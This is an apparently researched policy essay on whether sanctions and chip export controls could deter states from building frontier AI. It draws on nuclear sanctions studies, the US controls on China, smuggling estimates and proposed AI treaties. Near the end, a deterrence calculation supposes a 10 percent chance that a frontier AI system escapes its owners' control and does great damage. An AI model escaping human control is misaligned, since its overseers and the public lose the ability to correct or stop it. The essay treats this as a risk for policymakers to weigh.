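Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* compares sanctions with other ways of influencing a weapons program. For each country and year from 1945 to 2012, it records whether the country was subject to any of ten policies, including sanctions, military threats, foreign aid and defense agreements. The outcome is whether the country expanded or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year.

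Countries under nuclear sanctions reduced their plants in 6 percent of 208 country-years and expanded them in 16 percent. Without such sanctions, the figures were 9 and 14 percent. After adjusting for other policies and the period, Petrovics found no statistically clear effect of nuclear sanctions in either direction, and the estimated effect on reductions was slightly positive. These results support Petrovics's conclusion that nuclear sanctions are ineffective, but not the further claim that they may be worse than doing nothing.

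Two other policies had clearer effects. Military confrontations nearly doubled the odds that a country would expand its plants and nearly tripled the odds that it would reduce them. Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements raised the odds of a reduction by about 80 percent, with no clear effect on expansion. Foreign aid did not help, which Petrovics attributes to aid being a payment without a lasting commitment.

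These results are weaker than they look. The appendix lists 103 country-years with a reduction, of which 58 belong to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and 14 to South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea. The basic comparison includes 77 reductions, but only 45 are listed for countries outside the first five, so many of the 77 must be by these five established nuclear powers. They probably closed most of their plants because they had more than they needed.

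The effects of confrontation and cooperation also shrink, and are no longer statistically clear, when Petrovics compares each country only with itself over time. Petrovics attributes this to the small number of changes in each country. Suppliers may prefer to sign cooperation agreements with governments that are already losing interest in a bomb. The measure covers plants, not warheads, so a country could build more bombs every year and still be recorded as unchanged.

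Petrovics says Iran resumed nuclear work in 2005 after talks broke down and the UN imposed new sanctions, but the Security Council first sanctioned Iran in December 2006. Iran can't have been reacting to those sanctions, though it may have expected them.

Rupal Mehta is more favorable to sanctions in *Delaying Doomsday*, which studies countries that started toward a nuclear weapon and stopped short. She concludes that they are most likely to stop when others threaten them with sanctions and offer rewards that let leaders save face at home, especially if military force remains possible. Libya fits this pattern closely, but South Africa fits it poorly because none of the governments pressing it to give up its program was threatening to attack.

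Mehta and Petrovics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Petrovics's estimates link military confrontation to reductions as well as expansions, and Mehta does not recommend sanctions without rewards. The Arms Control Association's *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks* goes further, arguing that inducements and mutual conciliation were more important than sanctions in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. But most of those governments were also seeking better relations with the West, so almost any reward would have looked effective.

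Celia Reynolds and Wilfred Wan wrote a chapter on trends in sanctions and rewards for Solingen's volume, which draws mainly on Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea. Four countries are too few to show which tools worked, though the trends can show which ones senders preferred. Senders also choose their tools to suit the target, so a reward offered to a government that is ready to settle will look more effective than a sanction imposed on one that is not.

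### The commitment problem

A government may want sanctions relief but refuse to disarm because it doubts the relief will come. Suppose it must dismantle its program before the sanctioning country decides whether to lift the sanctions, and its leaders value the program at $30 billion and relief at $50 billion. If disarmament and relief happened at the same time, the leaders would gain $20 billion.

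Once leaders have dismantled a nuclear program, they have nothing left to trade. The country that imposed the sanctions may keep them and demand something else, perhaps on missiles or human rights. Suppose sanctions relief is worth $50 billion to the leaders and the program is worth $30 billion. If they see a 50 percent chance of relief, the promise is worth only $25 billion to them, so they keep the program. They would need to think the chance was better than 60 percent to give it up.

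Dividing the exchange into stages helps only up to a point. Suppose the target's leaders give up half their program, worth $15 billion, for half the relief, worth $25 billion. They can still expand the other half if the sender cheats, so the sender has more reason to deliver the relief. If that raises the chance of relief to 80 percent, the first stage is worth $20 billion to the leaders and they accept. Giving up the rest would again remove their leverage, and the chance would fall back to 50 percent. The remaining relief would then be worth $12.5 billion, less than the $15 billion they would give up, so they stop halfway and keep a capped program. Iran's 2015 deal was similar, with thousands of centrifuges still running and more in storage.

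Senders also face this problem, because a target may take the benefits and continue its program in secret. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) attributes the collapse of North Korea's 1994 deal to compliance failures by both sides.

Pauly argues that the problem has a second cause, which is that steps that make a threat more believable can make promises of relief less believable. A president who persuades Congress to write sanctions into law shows resolve, but may then need its approval to lift them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, also treats promises of restraint as a separate requirement for successful pressure.

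*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly's concluding chapter, illustrates this with ransomware. In 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock each. After a week only about 300 victims had paid. The threat was real because the files were already locked, but victims had little reason to believe that paying would get their files back.

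Pauly tests the argument by rating how believable the target found both threats and promises of restraint at different times. In South Africa from 1985 to 1988, and in Libya at five points between 1986 and March 2003, the threats were highly believable but the promises were not. Neither government made a nuclear concession at any of those times. Libya made one in December 2003, and *They Will Laugh at Us* rates both the threats and the promises as highly believable at that point.

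The ratings match the outcomes almost too well, and Pauly made them knowing what had happened. Pauly also thinks that Libya refused before 1998 mainly because the United States wanted to overthrow Gaddafi, and that South Africa disarmed for unrelated reasons. These two countries therefore provide only a few clear tests.

Pauly recommends tying each demand to its own sanctions. Before the 2015 deal, for example, the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy. Pauly also recommends keeping allies and legislators who oppose a deal from blocking it, and showing the target what the sender already knows, so that a confession will not bring new punishment. Another of Pauly's proposals is a separate office in the US Treasury for delivering relief. From 2009 to 2019, the Treasury added twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed. In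 the CNAS commentary, Miller suggests government export credits and guarantees, which could help where private banks and exporters are afraid to return.

None of this can bind a future president. Pauly lists 15 concessions by 12 governments. By Pauly's account, Ukraine, Libya, Iran and perhaps Iraq later suffered the punishment they had conceded to avoid. Miller also cites Iraq.

### Security from attack

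Sanctions relief does little for leaders who expect to lose a war after disarming. South Africa disarmed as its security improved, Libya sought assurances before disarming, and North Korea has said that security matters more to it than sanctions.

A threat of attack helps only if the target expects to be safer after complying, as in Libya's case. This complicates Mehta's advice to keep force available. Pauly notes that Iran began serious negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, the opposite of what a simple theory of threats would predict.

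### The five countries compared

In the table, "yes" means a condition favored giving way. The scores are judgments based on the histories in the earlier sections, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Condition | South Africa, 1989–91 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2012–15 | Iran, since 2018 | North Korea, since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the senders' trade | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
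| Rulers gain from open markets | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Broad coalition of senders | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Program far from a weapon | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Little future conflict expected with senders | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Relief believable | Yes | Partly, then no | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safe from attack after giving way | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
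| **Result** | Dismantled | Dismantled | Dismantled | Capped | Expanded, then bombed | Expanded |

The governments that gave way differed most clearly from those that refused in whether they could believe sanctions would be lifted. Security from attack distinguishes the two groups almost as well, though Iraq is an exception. Dependence on trade also matters, but it doesn't distinguish Libya, which gave way in 2003, from Iran, which refused after 2018. The two groups differed least in how broad the coalition against them was and how far they were from a weapon.

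The two Iranian columns are the most useful comparison because much stayed the same between them. When Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, it had the same supreme leader and president as in 2015 and was again losing most of its oil exports. But the United States had left the deal and was demanding an end to enrichment, and fewer governments supported its sanctions. The loss of promised relief is a good explanation for Iran's decision, though the tougher demand may have mattered as much.

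With seven conditions and only six columns, several explanations can fit equally well. Relief and security are especially hard to separate, because a sender that wants to overthrow a government usually doesn't intend to lift its sanctions either.

Fear can also produce concessions from a government that has been promised very little. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons after losing a war, while inspectors searched the country. Iran stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003, after the United States had invaded Iraq. Pauly attributes Iran's decision to fear of attack and finds no American attempt to reassure Iran beforehand, but considers the concession only partial.

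## Which inputs to frontier AI sanctions can cut off

Even if a target's leaders doubt that sanctions would ever end, a sender can still try supply denial. This approach looks promising against frontier AI, which relies on advanced chips that very few companies can make. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022, and those restrictions are the best available test of supply denial against AI.

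### What a frontier AI project consumes

Companies train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations on text, images and code. They need more computing to test the model and serve its users. They do all this computing on specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's, in data centers that can draw as much power as a small city. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough for it to work without delays. Chip factories print the circuits with lithography machines, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind.

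A project also needs people who can train large models, and it uses methods that other researchers have published. It can start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published the weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

| Input | Who controls supply | How fast a target can substitute | What denial affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and a few other American designers; TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them | Years, even for China | Growth and replacements |
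| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and American companies | Probably a decade or more for the best machines | Growth; also existing machines if their makers stop servicing them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | Several years | Growth, once stockpiles run out |
| Data centers and power | Mostly the target itself | A year or two for a large industrial state | Growth, and not by much |
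| Rented computing abroad | Data center owners, and the United States through the chips they use | Weeks if another provider will take the customer | Existing use as well as growth |
| Skilled people | The target's universities and foreign employers | Years if the target has few of its own | Mostly new hires |
| Published methods and weights | Nobody, after publication | At once | Future releases only |

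Most of these restrictions leave the target with whatever it already has. Rented computing is the main exception, because a provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a project.

People and ideas are much harder to withhold. The 2022 rules barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories, and some engineers left. But the ban didn't cover AI research, and China itself trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the unpublished weights of some powerful models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

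### Four years of rules and exceptions

The October 2022 rules stopped sales to China of Nvidia's best chips and the equipment to make comparable ones. They also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. Washington banned the first of these in 2023, restricted a later one, the H20, in April 2025, and allowed it again that summer.

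The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The new terms included a 25 percent charge and capped Chinese sales at half of American sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow China to buy about 900,000 H200s.

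That exception would have been very large. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 900,000 of them would have increased that total by nearly half. It is unclear how many arrived. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, describes documents showing that the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies, but Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

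Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them, by renting time on them in other countries. For example, The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers chips already abroad when their owner starts using them this way.

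The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is low enough to cover any serious training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, and frontier projects now use far more. A customer would gain little by splitting its work among many small data centers, because the rule counts linked sites together and training on unlinked ones would be very slow.

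Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

Congress may go further. In July 2026 lawmakers added three measures to the annual defense bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed them too, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

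- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

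The servicing clause could matter most in the long run because it is the only one of these measures that could reduce output from China's existing factories. Negotiators softened it from an outright ban. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands could lose substantial income by enforcing the clause.

### Huawei's output and smuggled chips

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped about 507,000 of them in 2024, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. For 2026, Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and some of Huawei's chips need two.

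These totals are less impressive when measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. It got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, and its 910C chip still uses South Korean memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory.

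Memory limits Huawei's production of AI chips, much as enriched uranium limited South Africa's production of nuclear weapons. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would soon have more than enough capacity. If so, withholding memory would slow Huawei a lot in the short run, and withholding more machines for making processors would have little effect. That should change as Chinese memory production grows toward 2030, because Epoch expects Huawei's weaker processors to become the main limit again.

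Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and Epoch puts the supply from legal imports and domestic production at about four times that. On those figures, smuggled chips made up between a fifth and more than half of China's computing power.

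The estimate is uncertain, but other evidence also points to a large trade. CNAS (2025) found Chinese online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 smuggled H100s in December 2024, though it considered the data unreliable. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* recounts that the Financial Times traced $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smuggling happens.

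### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese AI models lag much less than Chinese chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed.

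Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, on its own index.
- In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).
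- An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to be cautious about the shortest estimates, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Closed labs also have unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing model is probably longer than any of these estimates.

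None of these figures isolates the effect of the chip controls. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi, even though the controls don't limit Amazon's chip purchases. The gap therefore depends partly on which companies choose to publish their weights. It also hasn't clearly widened since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days behind. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind.

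Four years of controls have left China severely short of chips, but its models are only months behind. Smuggled chips and rented computing partly explain why the gap is so small. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. This lets a company with fewer chips copy some of what others spent heavily to learn.

American companies have recently made distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on computing could delay the model further, into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times the size. Shortages can slow a company,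 but they can also push it to find more efficient methods.

Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. A model that starts 64 days behind falls another day behind every day until its successor appears. The average lag would therefore grow by about three months, from about five months (64 + 91 days) with a release every six months to about eight months (64 + 182 days) with a release every year. It would grow more if each new model also started further behind.

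This is only a forecast, and the February deadline for existing data centers has not arrived. But the forecast suggests that rented computing has been one of the most important gaps in the controls. Washington took four years to close that gap, and the chips already inside China remain there.

### What the controls did not test

Washington designed the controls to slow China down, not to stop it. It left some sales legal throughout, and even the 2026 bills would allow some to continue. To keep an outside state from building frontier AI, the parties to an AI limits agreement would have to end those sales too. They would probably also try to cut off servicing, software updates and offshore computing on the first day, instead of over several years. A strict and sudden embargo could therefore probably hold a state back more than the controls have held back China, but an embargo might achieve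 less if the target had years of warning and could stockpile first.

The controls also offered China no way to get the chips back by limiting its AI development, so its refusal to slow down is not evidence of how it would respond to such an offer. The controls show how much a sender can withhold, but not whether threatening to withhold it would change a government's decision.

China is also not a typical target. It has its own chip designers, chip factories, engineers and power supply, and most countries lack the first two. A smaller state would find it much harder to replace Nvidia's chips, though it would also need to smuggle fewer of them to carry out its plans. This kind of embargo would be far weaker against the United States, which is home to Nvidia and several of the main toolmakers. Against China, the sender controlled or could influence almost every choke point, but not every coalition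 could do so.

The lag in months is also a poor guide to what would happen under an agreement, because it compares Chinese companies with American ones that are advancing as fast as they can. If the members of an agreement stopped, an outside state that was six months behind could catch up just by continuing. But it would no longer have ever-better foreign models to distill from, and it would have to pay for its own experiments, including the failed ones.

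### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Enriched uranium is the usual model for a material that governments can control in order to control a weapon. Chips are easier to control in some ways and harder in others:

| | Advanced AI chips | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | One company, TSMC, makes most of them; one company, ASML, makes the best lithography machines | A dozen or so countries can enrich uranium, and many have ore |
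| Shelf life | Perhaps five or six years of regular use | Hundreds of millions of years |
| Civilian use | Nearly all of them have civilian uses | Common below 5 percent uranium-235, rare near 90 percent |
| Amount needed | Thousands of chips at least, and far more at the frontier | Tens of kilograms for one bomb |
| Concealment | Easy to smuggle a few at a time; large data centers are hard to hide | A bomb's worth is easy to hide; enrichment plants can leave radioactive traces |

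The strongest argument for controlling chips is that so few companies can make them. North Korea and Iran both learned to make centrifuges with help from A. Q. Khan's network. No network could sell a government a working copy of TSMC's factories, which depend on thousands of specialized suppliers. China has spent many years and a great deal of money trying to build an equivalent, but its chipmaker SMIC still takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip, compared with about three for similar technology at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

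A stockpile of AI chips also seems likely to shrink quickly relative to new sales, which favors control, but mainly in a race. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a stockpile equal to one year's world sales would equal only 40 percent of the next year's sales and 16 percent of the year after that. If everyone else stopped building, however, the old chips could still train models as good as before, and better methods would let them train stronger ones. A stockpile could therefore become more dangerous for several years before the chips wore out.

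Civilian use makes chips much harder to police than enriched uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and uranium enriched to 90 percent has few civilian uses. The same chips can train a frontier model or analyze medical scans, depending on how many a company connects and what it runs on them. That is why the November 2026 rule limits total processing power. Checking that limit requires customer records and access to data centers, and an outside state would have no reason to provide either.

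Smugglers can pass chips off as ordinary servers, as the Malaysian trade records suggest. Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips, and the Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. But a determined state might be able to disable the tracking. Data centers are harder to hide than chips. A site with 100,000 H100s needs around 150 megawatts, as much power as 100,000 American homes use. It also needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. Outsiders could probably find such a site, though they might not be able to tell whether it was training a frontier model or running an online store.

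A partial embargo may also restrain AI more than it restrains a bomb program. If suppliers stop 90 percent of the uranium a state wants, the remaining tenth may still be enough for a bomb. A state that gets only a tenth of the chips it wants has a tenth of the computing power, so each training run takes ten times as long or has to be much smaller. An embargo on chips can therefore be useful even with a good deal of smuggling, as long as training methods don't improve so quickly that a tenth of the chips is enough.

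## Whether sanctions could deter a state from building frontier AI outside an agreement

Suppose a group of governments agrees to limit frontier AI and another government decides to build it anyway. The members could withhold chips from that state, stop trading with it and shut its banks out of their payment systems. These sanctions would work if the threat of them kept the state's leaders from starting, or if the losses made them stop before they finished. No agreement to limit frontier AI exists yet, so any judgment about whether sanctions would work has to draw on the nuclear and missile cases, the chip controls on China and the published proposals for an agreement.

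Governments have begun to discuss limits on AI. World leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September 2026, and Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed this but asked for practical solutions. That week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban. Its only provision for other countries is a policy of seeking agreements and using tools "such as export controls." Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*) thought the bill was unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans then controlled.

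### Penalties in the published proposals

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they regulate AI. Member states would enforce its standards through their own trade laws, "prohibiting the import of goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. A carmaker that used an AI system from an uncertified country might be unable to sell its cars in any member state.

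In the strictest version of the plan, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions itself to be certified. Normally, each government has to decide anew whether to punish a violator, and each would prefer that the others bear the cost. Under this plan, the restrictions would continue unless governments acted to end them. But if a few key markets left, others might follow, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could put its frontier project under its defense ministry and argue that the rules don't apply.

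*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted peaceful nuclear technology alongside limits on its dangers. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use export controls and other tools to keep nonmembers from undercutting them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. If the executive council found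 a violation, its options would include demanding that the country give up AI hardware and issuing a "call for sanctions."

The draft also allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, after trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But members only have to try those steps first "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations." A country close to finishing a dangerous system would probably count as an emergency, so members might skip sanctions in the most serious cases. Scher and colleagues don't assume that penalties will be enough, and note that penalties did not stop North Korea. Their draft requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips, but a defiant government might refuse.

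*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* considers the harder case in which the superpowers won't cooperate at first. The agreement it proposes would take effect once members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Penalties for each step toward dangerous AI would be fixed in advance, rising from tighter export controls to "full economic isolation." According to the paper, even this may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

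Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects penalties to have even less effect on great powers. Finke thinks that unless members can switch off one another's AI hardware, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### The deterrence condition applied to AI

By the condition used earlier for nuclear weapons, leaders go ahead if the expected gain on the left is larger than the expected loss on the right:

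$$p \times B - C > d \times e \times S \times T$$

The value of the prize, B, could be far higher for frontier AI than for a bomb. A bomb mainly protects a government from attack. Frontier AI might also raise economic growth, speed up weapons research and, some strategists think, give its owner a permanent lead over every rival. But B should count only gains that a state can't get while complying with the agreement. Companies sell access to advanced AI in much of the world, whereas nobody sells nuclear weapons, so a government that mostly wants better hospitals and factories may gain little from owning a frontier project.

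Withholding chips lowers the chance of success, p, and raises the cost, C, whether or not the leaders mind economic hardship.

The chance of detection, d, is high for a project with 100,000 chips but would fall as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same project would need fewer than 4,000 chips after three years. A 2026 article in Persuasion warns that such efficiency gains could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

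Members would also have to agree on what they had detected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes workable checks, including special hardware inside data centers, but a state outside the agreement would be unlikely to let anyone install that hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods adds that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. A government that disliked sanctions could cite any doubt about what a data center was computing as a reason to delay them.

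The established nuclear powers have mostly shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues doubt that powerful countries have the same common interest in regulating AI, since some may see inspections as a way to learn their rivals' secrets. A weaker common interest would lower e, the chance that members impose sanctions and keep them in place.

North Korea and Russia are already under heavy sanctions, so new ones would add little to their yearly loss, S. Both would still have trouble getting enough chips.

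### Months to build, years to coerce

The length of sanctions in years, T, is a bigger problem for AI than for weapons, because an AI project may finish before the sanctioned state's losses build up. The table compares how long past pressure took to win a concession with the pace of AI development. Its data center figure is from Finke.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| American action against Banco Delta Asia, September 2005 | North Korea agrees to shut down its reactor, February 2007 | 17 months |
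| EU oil embargo on Iran, July 2012 | Interim nuclear deal, November 2013 | 17 months |
| UN trade ban on Iraq, August 1990 | Iraq accepts long-term monitoring, November 1993 | 39 months |
| UN sanctions on Libya, March 1992 | Libya hands over the Lockerbie suspects, April 1999 | 7 years |
| Start of work on a frontier data center | Completion, in the fastest case so far | about 4 months |
| One major model from Moonshot | The next | about 6 months |

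In 17 months, a company on Moonshot's schedule would be close to releasing its third new model. These are some of the quicker cases. The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026, more than 19 years after the first UN sanctions on Iran, still left the winding down of Iran's nuclear program to a later deal, according to the text published by Dawn.

Threats can work much faster than sanctions. In 1977, South Africa abandoned its nuclear test site within weeks of being threatened, though it kept building the bomb. Members of an AI agreement would also have more time to act against a state with few chips or engineers, which would need much longer than one model generation to catch up.

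Sanctions might also end even though the project succeeded, as most American sanctions on India and Pakistan did within three years of their 1998 nuclear tests. Leaders who expect a working AI system to make them too powerful or too useful to isolate will count only the losses they suffer before it is ready. If building it takes m years, the expected length of the sanctions is then

$$p \times m + (1 - p) \times T$$

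A state's leaders may expect sanctions to end once they have built frontier AI. If they have a 40 percent chance of building it in one year, and would face five years of sanctions if they failed, they can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 years of sanctions on average, instead of five. North Korea gives them reason to be less confident that success would end sanctions, since it built a bomb and is still sanctioned.

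### Three hypothetical states

The numbers below are invented, and no leader would know the real ones. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Small economy without a chip industry | Mid-sized oil exporter | Great power with its own chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the system (B) | 200 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Cost (C) | 10 | 40 | 300 |
| **Expected gain** | **50** | **120** | **2,200** |
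| Chance of detection (d) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of lasting sanctions (e) | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Loss per year (S) | 10 | 80 | 600 |
| Years (T) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Expected loss** | **32** | **180** | **855** |
| **Decision** | Goes ahead | Holds back | Goes ahead |

If the small economy can still buy chips, as assumed in its figures, even likely and painful trade sanctions fail to deter it. If a chip embargo halves its chance of success to 15 percent, its expected gain falls to $20 billion and it is deterred. It would be deterred at any chance below 21 percent, so its decision depends on whether the embargo holds.

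The oil exporter can afford to buy chips and hire engineers before an agreement begins. CNAS (2025), for example, recommends that the United States keep working with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on secure data centers, with safeguards to protect its own lead in computing. In the table, the exporter is deterred because its main customers join the sanctions. If one large buyer keeps importing its oil, as China has done with Iran's, and the yearly loss falls to $30 billion, the expected loss is $67.5 billion, less than the $120 billion gain, and the exporter goes ahead. The loss has to exceed about $53 billion a year to deter it. If success after one year would end the sanctions, the expected loss would be $122 billion even with all its customers taking part, barely more than the gain.

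The great power's decision depends mainly on how much it values the system. Members would need a 77 percent chance of lasting sanctions to deter it, which seems far out of reach. But suppose its leaders thought a successful project had a 10 percent chance of escaping their control and doing $25 trillion of damage to their own country. The average value of the system would fall to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 25, or $2 trillion. The expected gain from the project would then be $700 billion, low enough that the leaders would hold back even though sanctions were no more likely than before. Persuading a great power that the technology is dangerous may therefore do more to deter it than threatening its trade.

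### Why deterrence might work

Sanctions look most likely to deter a state if the United States and China both support the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the two could bring in nearly every other country through influence, benefits and, where necessary, sanctions. Together with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the United States and China would control almost everything needed to make advanced chips. A small state that defied them could not build its own chip industry in time to matter.

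Smuggling and existing stocks would weaken the embargo, as they have in China, and so would more efficient training. If the computation needed for training keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a state held to a tenth of the chips it wanted could make up the difference in a little over two years. But some of that progress comes from research published in other countries, so an agreement that also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does, could slow it.

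Most countries also depend heavily on trade with the agreement's likely members, and Miller credits this kind of dependence with preventing nuclear programs. Because of the selection effect, an agreement could be deterring dozens of countries even if many of the sanctions it imposed on others had failed.

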